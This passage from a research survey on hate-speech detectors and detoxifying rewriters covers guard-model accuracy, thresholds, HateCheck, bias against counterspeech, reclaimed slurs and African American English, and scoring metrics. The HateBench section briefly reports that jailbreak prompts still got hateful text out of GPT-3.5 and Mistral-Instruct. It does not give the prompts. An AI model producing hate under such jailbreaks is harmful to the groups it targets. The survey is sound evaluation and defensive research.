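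Splitting the policy into separate questions did not reliably help. The researchers asked, for example, whether a text targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive, and counted it as hateful only if both answers were yes. On three of the sets, this improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. On the fourth, one model's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17. However, a moderator can see from the separate answers which condition decided a case, which is useful in an appeal.

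### Checking a message or a reply

Inan and colleagues treat checking a user's message and checking a chatbot's reply as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots supply it. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe. The same model makes both checks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

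When a user's message contains offensive text, the check on it has to consider what the user wants. "Lazy cow" appears both in a request to summarise Martin's message and in a request for something nastier to call Dana. In a reply, the same words may be an accurate translation or a new insult, and it is impossible to tell which without the request.

The Qwen team found that public test sets differ more in how they label users' messages than in how they label replies. It suspects that some developers let doubtful requests through and rely on checking the reply, while others block them at the start. Letting them through is better for people who report abuse, because their messages contain the abuse they are reporting.

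Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so a guard that waits for the end may act after the user has read the insult. *FreoStream* (2026) describes guards that judge each new token (a word or part of a word) together with the user's message and the reply so far, and stop the reply at the first unsafe token. One version of Qwen3Guard works similarly but raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms. The Qwen team reports that judging a reply before it is complete lowers accuracy by about two points on average.

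### Finding the offending words

A system that rewrites text must locate the words to change. Matching the text against a word list does this automatically. If a classifier gives only one score for the whole text, a developer can delete each word in turn and score the text again. Suppose "That lazy cow has cost us two weekends" scores 0.85. The score stays at 0.85 without "weekends" but falls to 0.75 without "lazy" and to 0.40 without "cow", so "cow" contributes most. This method takes one extra check per word, and it can mislead if a text contains two strong insults, because the score stays high when either one is deleted.

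A developer could instead train a model to label every word, but people would first have to mark the offensive words in many texts, and they often disagree about where the offence starts. The Qwen team generated such labels automatically. At each point in an unsafe reply, it had several language models continue the text. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model classified the text so far as unsafe, the team marked that point as the start of the unsafe part. Without the second condition, a harmless opening could be labelled unsafe because of what the models wrote next.

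The team then asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of cases, Qwen3Guard first flagged the reply within that sentence. This is good enough for stopping a reply, but the result covers all kinds of unsafe content, and Qwen3Guard marks only where that content starts. Every later token gets the same label, so the method could not separate "lazy cow" from the harmless complaint about two lost weekends.

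Deleting words to see how the score changes also fails on "people like her shouldn't be let near a client", because the claim itself is offensive. Each deletion would change the score only slightly, so a rewriting system that relied on those changes would have nothing sensible to replace.

### Thresholds and base rates

A detector that gives a score also needs a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 20,000 (2%) are offensive. At one threshold, the detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of inoffensive messages. It catches 18,000 offensive messages but also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 inoffensive ones. Precision is 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four flags are wrong.

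The platform could raise the threshold. If recall fell to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%, the detector would catch 14,000 offensive messages and wrongly flag 9,800. Precision would rise to 59%, but missed messages would triple from 2,000 to 6,000. The higher threshold makes more sense if the system deletes what it flags. If it only sends flagged messages to a human moderator, the lower threshold may be worth the moderator's extra work.

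Test results can hide this problem, because many test sets contain a much higher share of offensive text than real platforms do. On a test set of 1,000 offensive and 1,000 inoffensive messages, the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 95% precision and an F1 of 0.92. On the million messages above, its F1 would be 0.41.

The right threshold also depends on how strict the labellers were. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 0.83 in loose mode and 0.69 in strict mode on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to chatbots. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, it scored 0.76 in loose mode and 0.91 in strict mode. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test. A developer can't make that choice for new messages without labelling some of them first.

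### HateCheck and small decision models

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests which kinds of text detectors get wrong, which a single overall score cannot show. The researchers based its 29 tests on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests cover hateful expressions, and 11 cover harmless ones that look similar. The tests contain 3,728 short English sentences, many made from templates by filling in the names of different groups. Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped cases where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

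They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on identity and a threshold of 0.5:

| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with swear words | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 74% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84% |
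| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 54% |
| Rejection of hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 4% |

Perspective was good at telling harmless swearing from hate, but it reacted to a group's name next to a violent word even when the sentence opposed violence. It also did badly on quoted hate and reclaimed slurs. Overall, it classified 90% of the hateful sentences and 48% of the harmless ones correctly. Two BERT models did worse overall, and one was right on only 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with about 70% for the other groups. SiftNinja, a commercial tool, instead missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

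Paschalides and colleagues ran newer models on the same sentences in 2026. They were mainly interested in structured decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and do not write text. Some are small enough to run on one modest graphics card. The table gives macro-F1 for three of these models, for CoPE and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

| Model | HateCheck | Dynamic | HateXplain | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
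| GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Jev | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CoPE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Laya | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Decider | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Perspective's HateCheck results from 2020 come to about 0.70 on this measure. The best models now avoid most of the errors that HateCheck exposed. Some of the gain may come from having the test sentences in their training data, since the sentences have been public for years. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result only shows that a particular weakness is absent.

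GPT-6 Sol does much worse on HateXplain and MHS, which contain comments from social media, than on Dynamic, which consists of sentences that people wrote to fool detectors. Part of the difficulty is telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones. When HateXplain's labels distinguished the two, GPT-6 Sol classed 42% of the offensive posts as hateful, and a simple word-frequency classifier trained on those labels did slightly better on the three-way task. The small Decider model scored highest on MHS, so a detector's rank on somebody else's data is a poor basis for choosing it.

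Smaller models are attractive because they are cheaper. At the rates Paschalides and colleagues paid, checking a million HateCheck-length texts would cost about $33 with Jev and $1,177 with GPT-6 Sol. Jev was also faster, taking about a third of a second per text, against 1.4 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. For a platform that checks every message, it is probably sensible to run a cheap model first and send uncertain cases to a larger one. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues improved the results on all three datasets they tried by referring Laya's least confident verdicts to GPT-6 Sol.

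### Text written by language models

Most detectors learned from comments written by people, so they might miss hate written by a language model. HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, tested this. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They asked nine language models for negative, neutral and positive texts about 34 identity groups, both directly and with two jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Removing refusals and other unusable answers from the 16,524 responses left 10,953 texts, of which 5,054 were hateful.

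OpenAI's safeguards held up in three of its four models in the study. GPT-4, which had produced 312 hateful texts in the original study, now produced none. The newly added GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS also produced none. One of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5, which produced 455. Mistral-Instruct, also new to the study, produced 1,253.

On the original study's human-labelled texts, the best detectors in the re-run were TweetHate and OpenAI's two moderation models, all with an F1 of about 0.84. Perspective scored 0.82. OpenAI's current moderation model came first on the new texts, but their labels came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Becker and colleagues think this shared origin probably raised its score. GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of 900 texts, and most of its errors were harmless texts labelled as hateful.

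The scores varied widely with the source of the text. OpenAI's current moderation model scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.66 on text from GPT-4 and 0.52 on comments written by people. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still do worse on text from newer models. But part of the gap comes from the share of texts that were hateful. In the original study, 72% of the usable GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts. A detector with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate on both groups would score 0.91 on the first and 0.76 on the second. GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful, so the re-run could not test how well detectors would recognise hate from it.

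Becker and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to give the best overall F1, but a threshold that works best on average can be a poor choice for the people the detector is supposed to protect. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. A language model had written one of the harmless texts in the voice of someone glad to be gay. The original study's results do not show this problem, which Becker and colleagues attribute to their thresholds.

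### Implicit hate

Implicit hate speech attacks people without slurs or open insults. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel*, divide it into three kinds by what a reader needs to know to recognise it. Some comments are clear from the words alone, such as one telling Black people to go back to the cotton fields. Others depend on a hidden reference. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships. The third kind depends on the situation, as in "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which could be sincere.

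Their system, FAID, first sorts each comment into one of these kinds. A small transformer classifies plain comments in a few hundredths of a second. For hidden references, a large language model explains what the comment may refer to, and a smaller model classifies the comment and explanation together. When the situation is missing, the large model tries to infer it using written guidance that the system revised during training.

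Wang and colleagues tested FAID on two English and two Chinese collections. Its accuracy was 82% and 70% on the English ones and 75% and 91% on the Chinese ones. GPT-4, given a few examples, reached 75%, 64%, 72% and 83%, in the same order. Other methods had a higher F1 score than FAID on two of the four collections. For hidden references, FAID also continued its training on the unlabelled test comments, using its own guesses as labels. A live system that receives one new message at a time would lack this advantage.

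GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its scores are weak evidence of how well today's best detectors handle hidden references. Missing context is a harder problem that a better model won't necessarily solve. FAID failed to flag "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which alludes to the persecution of minorities, but a holiday company could send the same sentence to its customers. Without the rest of the conversation, neither a detector nor a person could tell the two uses apart.

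### Languages other than English

The Qwen team compared guard models on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in about 40 languages. These are the F1 scores for some of the models:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
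| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The two best models in English are among the worst in Arabic, so a model's English score is no guide to its performance in other languages. The gap is much smaller for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team translated training examples into 15 more languages, which probably helped. Qwen3Guard's scores come from its developer's own tests. In loose mode, it loses nearly half its score in the less common languages, presumably because it labels much of the offensive text in those languages "controversial". Llama Guard scores low in every language, possibly because its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness.

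Older classifiers have similar gaps. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. They also cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A platform that used one threshold for every language would therefore miss abuse in Hindi and remove harmless comments in German.

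A single score per language doesn't explain such errors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has more detailed tests in ten languages, with 27 types of sentence in most and 25 in Mandarin. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases. A translated test set can also miss insults that exist only in the target language, so native speakers need to write at least some of the examples.

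### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective began as a tool for comment sections but became a standard way to test language models. In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman explained that researchers usually give a model the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, collect its completions and score them with Perspective. She said Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used this test. Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, but Vasserman warned that removing too much could leave a model unable to discuss groups who often face abuse.

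Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it or compared it with other systems, mostly to see how well it agreed with other labels. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. Errors in Perspective's scores matter more for the 140 papers that used it as a measuring instrument, because those errors became part of their findings.

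Hartmann and colleagues argue that unannounced updates had already damaged this research. Their main evidence is *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which describes the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts. The paper's count of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% rather than the reported 49%. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public ranking of language models. Only 13 models' toxicity results changed, but this moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

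Perspective's documentation told users that scores could change without notice and that it could not announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues accept that there was good reason to update it, because slurs and coded language change. A detector frozen in 2017 would miss much current abuse. Their stronger complaint is that Perspective had no version numbers that researchers could cite or return to. An archive of old versions would have let researchers keep a fixed standard while moderators used the latest version.

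Nobody will be able to run Perspective after 31 December 2026. Researchers with a new way to make a model less toxic will still be able to read published scores, but they won't be able to score new outputs on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts.

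In its notice closing Perspective, Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and points to other tools that Perspective inspired. None of the main candidates is a straightforward replacement. Detoxify is open, but it covers only seven languages and was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects a similar notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind its default name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can run on a researcher's own computer, which prevents silent updates, but a small change to the policy text can change their scores.

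Hartmann and colleagues want an independent, publicly governed replacement, and they ask Jigsaw to release its old models and rating guidelines. Until such a replacement exists, the safest choice for new research is an open model with a fixed version and a published policy, along with human labels for a sample. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise researchers to publish the texts their models generate and the date they scored them, so that others can at least rescore the same texts when a detector changes or closes.

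## When detectors silence the people they should protect

People who answer a hateful post often have to quote part of it, and members of an insulted group sometimes adopt the insult as a name for themselves. Detectors often misclassify both kinds of text. These errors mostly affect the people that rules against hate are supposed to protect. Speakers of African American English face a similar problem even when they write about unrelated subjects.

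### Counterspeech that quotes hate

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or false claim. To test whether models mistake it for hate, Gligorić and colleagues used existing collections that pair such claims with replies. They kept only human experts' replies to hate speech, but some replies to misinformation came from ordinary social media users. In one pair, the claim is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest phrase shared by the claim and reply averaged 3.4 words. Two people checked a sample of 160 texts and confirmed that the claims used the offending language and the replies only mentioned it.

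The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall but still took 20% of the replies to hate for uses of it. The researchers then asked these models and several trained classifiers the usual moderation question, whether a text was hateful:

| Detector | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
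| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |

Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged few replies, mainly because it flagged few replies of any kind. The percentages imply a sample of only about 90 replies, so GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is just two replies. Its ten-reply lead over Perspective's toxicity score is more convincing.

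Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag a reply. It flagged 29% of the replies to hate that contained them and 7% of those that didn't, although the 29% is probably only two replies out of seven. For replies to misinformation, the figures were 25% and 10%. Human readers tend to find a slur less offensive in quotation marks than in an indirect report, so a system that quotes carefully may offend readers less and still be flagged by a detector.

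The errors also depended on which group a reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jews, but less than 1% of those that defended migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar gap, and it caught 98% of the hate against Jews but only 54% of the hate against migrants. A model that is more sensitive to attacks on a group can therefore also wrongly flag more of the replies that defend it.

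Gligorić and colleagues then added three things to GPT-4's prompt: an explanation of the difference between use and mention, a statement that quoting hate to rebut it is not hateful, and five worked examples. The reasoning in each example first established whether the text used or mentioned hateful language, then whether it was hateful. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate that GPT-4 caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. With only the explanation or only the examples, wrongly flagged replies fell to about 5%.

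With 10,000 replies and 10,000 hateful posts, the new prompt would spare 734 replies and miss another 239 hateful posts. If hate is more than about three times as common as counterspeech, total errors would go up. A platform might still prefer the new prompt, because deleting a rebuttal can leave the hateful claim unanswered. How much more harmful content is missed also depends on the model and the task. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of misinformation caught fell by 27% under the same method. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people could get harmful posts through by disguising them as counterspeech.

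GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer guard models make the same mistake. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate, including counterspeech, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results for the three guard models in two of the 11 languages:

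| Guard model | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

The smallest model flagged about 65% of counterspeech. PolyGuard produced more false positives and more false negatives in Arabic than in English, so changing the threshold for Arabic could not close both gaps. Individual native speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the two types of Arabic sentences, so the sentences were not unusually obscure.

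Developers built these guards to check chatbot requests, so social media posts are outside their intended use. All three researchers also have ties to a company that develops detectors like those their paper favours. But they used public models and public test sentences, so others can repeat the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gets nearly all of HateCheck right, so a platform that can afford a large model should be able to avoid most of these errors, at least on simple English sentences.

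Commercial services have had the same problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of them in 2024 and read 928 texts that the services had flagged but the test sets labelled as not hateful. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and neutral texts that merely named a group made up 6% to 27%. In one test set, Google's service marked 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. The researchers also thought that 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives were hateful texts that had been mislabelled.

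In a field study on a neighbourhood-based social network, five moderation algorithms, including recent language models, also disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Other users did the same, so leaving the decision to people would not solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment, just seeing such posts flagged worsened Black Americans' view of the community and of their place in it.

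### Reclaimed slurs

A group reclaims a slur when its members start using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. HateCheck includes the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you". According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four models in the original HateCheck study classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses correctly, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. They also describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, in which the Twitter accounts of a significant number of prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly as practice in coping with real hostility.

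In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of the affected groups whether they would want a moderation model to report posts as hate speech. The raters came from networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research. There were 300 posts, 100 with the n-word, 100 with the f-word (a slur for gay men) and 100 with the b-word, and six to nine people rated the posts for each word. They judged each post twice, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not.

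For posts with the n-word, Perspective's identity-attack score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of raters who would report the post if its author were not Black, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if the author were Black. Perspective therefore scored these posts almost as if none of the authors were Black. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal, and for the b-word, the score was slightly closer to the judgements about authors from the group the word targets. One post about smoking 20 cigarettes used the ordinary British word for them and scored 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would report it.

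*Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) used the same 300 posts to test eight systems that might replace Perspective. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and four were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat). The researchers compared each system's verdict with the raters' majority vote on whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. If a system gave only a safety warning, they counted it as "derogatory".

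"Purpose" in the title refers to whether a developer built a system for moderation, not to the speaker's purpose. This explained little about how well the systems performed. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it was built on, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat and flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Agreement with the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word it was almost always below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation beat this, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

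The systems' written policies differ on reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. An affectionate use does neither, so the rule as written should permit it, but the model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear whether a friendly use of a slur is allowed. WildGuard's documentation lists a category for toxic language and hate speech but does not define it.

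Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved GPT-4o, omni-moderation and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. Adding a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy raised ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because the model became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real abuse. The models' explanations repeated words from the definitions whichever verdict they gave, which suggests that the definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they interpreted the posts.

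The researchers conclude that a platform can correct a system's treatment of reclaimed slurs only if the policy is in the prompt, where people can see and edit it. They treated Llama Guard 3 as fixed, but it may be more adjustable than they suggest, because Llama Guard's original design lets developers edit its categories. Even a visible, precise policy doesn't identify the speaker, and the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another.

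That missing fact also weakens the comparison. The raters assumed that the author belonged to the group when they decided whether a use was reclaimed, but the first prompt did not tell the models to assume this. The prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement may have come from that assumption rather than the definitions. The raters also agreed no better than chance about whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed, so their majority vote on those uses is a poor standard for judging a model. The finding that WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post is more robust because it would hold under almost any reasonable labels.

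### Dialect and the people who label it

African American English has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that widely used training sets associated features of the dialect with toxicity, and that models trained on them learned the association. Sabadin and colleagues report that these models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The people who rated the tweets were part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues told raters the likely dialect of a tweet, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

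*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) studied how raters' beliefs and identities affect their judgements of toxicity. Raters with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. A detector trained on these raters' labels would learn to flag Black people's ordinary speech and overlook attacks on them, and changing its threshold would not fix both errors.

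*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found similar bias in toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. It gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as standard American English, and scores for "identity hate" 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not show how many texts a platform would flag, because if most scores are very low, even an eightfold difference may leave both kinds of text below the threshold for flagging. Ghimire built an interactive tool that lets people move the threshold and see how a rule that looks neutral can turn biased scores into unequal treatment.

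Biased filters also affect what language models learn. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English from training data, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. Models trained on such data learn from few examples of ordinary conversation in the dialect.

After that first stage, developers often train the chatbot further with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English. The models also often gave lower scores to texts in the dialect and favoured answers in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. A chatbot trained with such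 a model could learn to avoid the dialect even without a rule against it.

### Whose judgement should count

Researchers usually ask several people to label each text and then combine their answers. The method they use to combine them matters most for the texts in this section, because even members of the same group disagree about them. Chance and colleagues found that raters disagreed about whether to report a post even when asked to assume that the writer was a member of the group or an outsider. For posts by a member, agreement was only 0.17 to 0.20 for all three slurs, where 0 is the agreement expected at random. For posts by an outsider, it was 0.25 for the b-word and -0.06 for the n-word.

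Some of the disagreement came from differences in what raters knew. When a post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", one rater took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history with a slur also contributed.

The most common way to combine raters' answers is a majority vote. It is simple, reduces the effect of careless answers and gives developers one clear label to train on. But it treats a vote of four to three like a vote of seven to none, and it can erase the view of a small group. Suppose ten people rate a post about Muslims, and three of them are Muslim. If all three call it hateful and the other seven do not, the post goes into the training data as harmless.

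Developers can instead give more weight to raters from the targeted group. If each of the three Muslim raters counted three times, the post would be labelled hateful by nine votes to seven. The case for weighting is that these raters are more likely to recognise a coded insult or a friendly use of a slur, and mistakes in either direction harm them. But the weight of three is arbitrary, and some posts target several groups at once. Of the 300 posts in the reclaimed-slur study, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and one rater did not feel comfortable judging posts about groups they did not belong to. Weighting also requires people to read a lot of abuse aimed at them. Developers still have to decide what to do when the group itself is split, which Chance and colleagues found to be the normal case.

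Another method is to train a model to predict each rater's answer separately. The model learns from the text and from a representation of the rater, based on past answers or on details such as age and background. This preserves minority views and lets a platform treat a doubtful case, where the model estimates that perhaps 60% of raters would report the post, differently from a clear one that 95% would report. However, the method needs many labels from each person, and predictions based on demographic details can turn into stereotypes about what Black or gay people think. Someone still has to decide whose predicted answers count when the platform chooses whether to delete a post.

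The difficulty extends beyond slurs. In Sabadin and colleagues' comparison, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences from the French version of HateCheck as hateful. A detector that flagged those sentences would be marked wrong on the test, even though many of the people who read them considered them hateful.

The most sensible policy is probably to recruit enough raters from the targeted group, keep all their answers, and let the system act automatically only when most of them agree. A platform can send the remaining posts to human moderators who know the community, while a rewriting tool has the easier option of leaving the author's words alone.

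### How a wrong flag becomes a wrong rewrite

None of these studies tested rewriting directly, but a system that uses a detector to choose what to rewrite will inherit the detector's mistakes. Suppose a user drafts a complaint that includes the sentence "My manager said he didn't want a queer on the front desk". A detector that reacts to "queer" flags it, and the system suggests "My manager said he didn't want me on the front desk". The new sentence is polite and still describes a grievance, but it no longer contains evidence of discrimination.

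Counterspeech can lose its point in the same way. "It is ignorant to claim that gay people are a burden to society" might become "It is wrong to make negative claims about people". Readers would no longer know which claim the writer was rejecting, so people who hold that view would have no reason to reconsider it.

The risk grows if the system keeps rewriting until the detector's score falls below a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. Naming gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 compared with naming the majority group, while the term "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. If a man's description of himself as gay scored 0.60 and the threshold were 0.50, replacing "gay" with "LGBTQ+" might be enough for the sentence to pass. The system would then have replaced the word he uses for himself, although he had insulted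 nobody.

The closest evidence on dialect comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which used a language model to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English. It then gave six open models the beginning of a text and compared the probabilities they assigned to a continuation in each variety. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six favoured standard English even when the text began in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers of this preference.

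This experiment measured preferences between continuations, so it does not show how often a model would change a user's existing words. But a rewriting model also has to choose between likely wordings. If someone asks it only to remove the swearing from "Ain't nobody got time for his damn excuses", it could return "Nobody has time for his excuses", which also removes the person's way of talking.

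The researchers reduced the bias by changing the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the difference between each model's activity on African American English and on standard English, then added this average at four of the model's layers. This shifted the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives they tried, which included prompting and further training, and mostly preserved fluency in standard English. Only people who run the model themselves can use this method, so users of a commercial chatbot have to rely on instructions such as "keep my dialect".

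A wrong rewrite can do less damage than a wrong deletion if the author sees the suggestion and can reject it. It can do more damage if the system rewrites a complaint before a moderator reads it, because the moderator may not know that it contained a slur. Systems should therefore show what they changed and give moderators the original. Before rewriting, they should also check whether the writer is using an offensive word or only mentioning it, as Gligorić and colleagues prompt models to do for hate detection. They should not change the words people use for themselves. Some people will falsely claim to belong to a group so that they can keep a slur, but if they use it to attack someone else, the system can still rewrite the attack without changing how they describe themselves.

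## How a rewrite is scored

A rewrite can fail by staying offensive, changing the meaning or reading badly. Researchers usually score these separately, as style accuracy, similarity and fluency, then combine the three scores into one number to rank systems.

*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) recounts how researchers added the measures one at a time. Early studies reported only style accuracy, the share of outputs that a classifier places in the intended style. A program could score well by producing a polite sentence that had little to do with the input, so researchers began to measure similarity to the input too. Sentences that passed both tests could still be unnatural, so they added a measure of fluency.

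### The three measures

Some of the most detailed formulas come from TextDetox, the competition that the GemDetox system entered in 2025. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe the 2024 versions:

- Style accuracy is the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the rewrite is neutral.
- Similarity compares the meaning of the original and the rewrite. A model called LaBSE turns each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
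- Fluency is the overlap in short character sequences between the rewrite and a reference, a rewrite of the same sentence by a person. This measure is called ChrF.

ChrF is a strange way to measure fluency, because a natural sentence scores badly if it uses different words from the reference. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) replaced it with XCOMET, a model for grading translations that takes the original, the rewrite and the reference as input. They also made similarity a weighted sum of closeness to the original (40%) and closeness to the reference (60%).

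References still cause problems. People write Tatar online with either Russian or Tatar letters, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests that its system scored lower on the competition's data because it used only Russian letters.

### The joint score

The joint score, J, multiplies the three measures for each sentence and averages the products over the test set. For n sentences:

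J = (1/n) × the sum of (style accuracy × similarity × fluency) for each sentence

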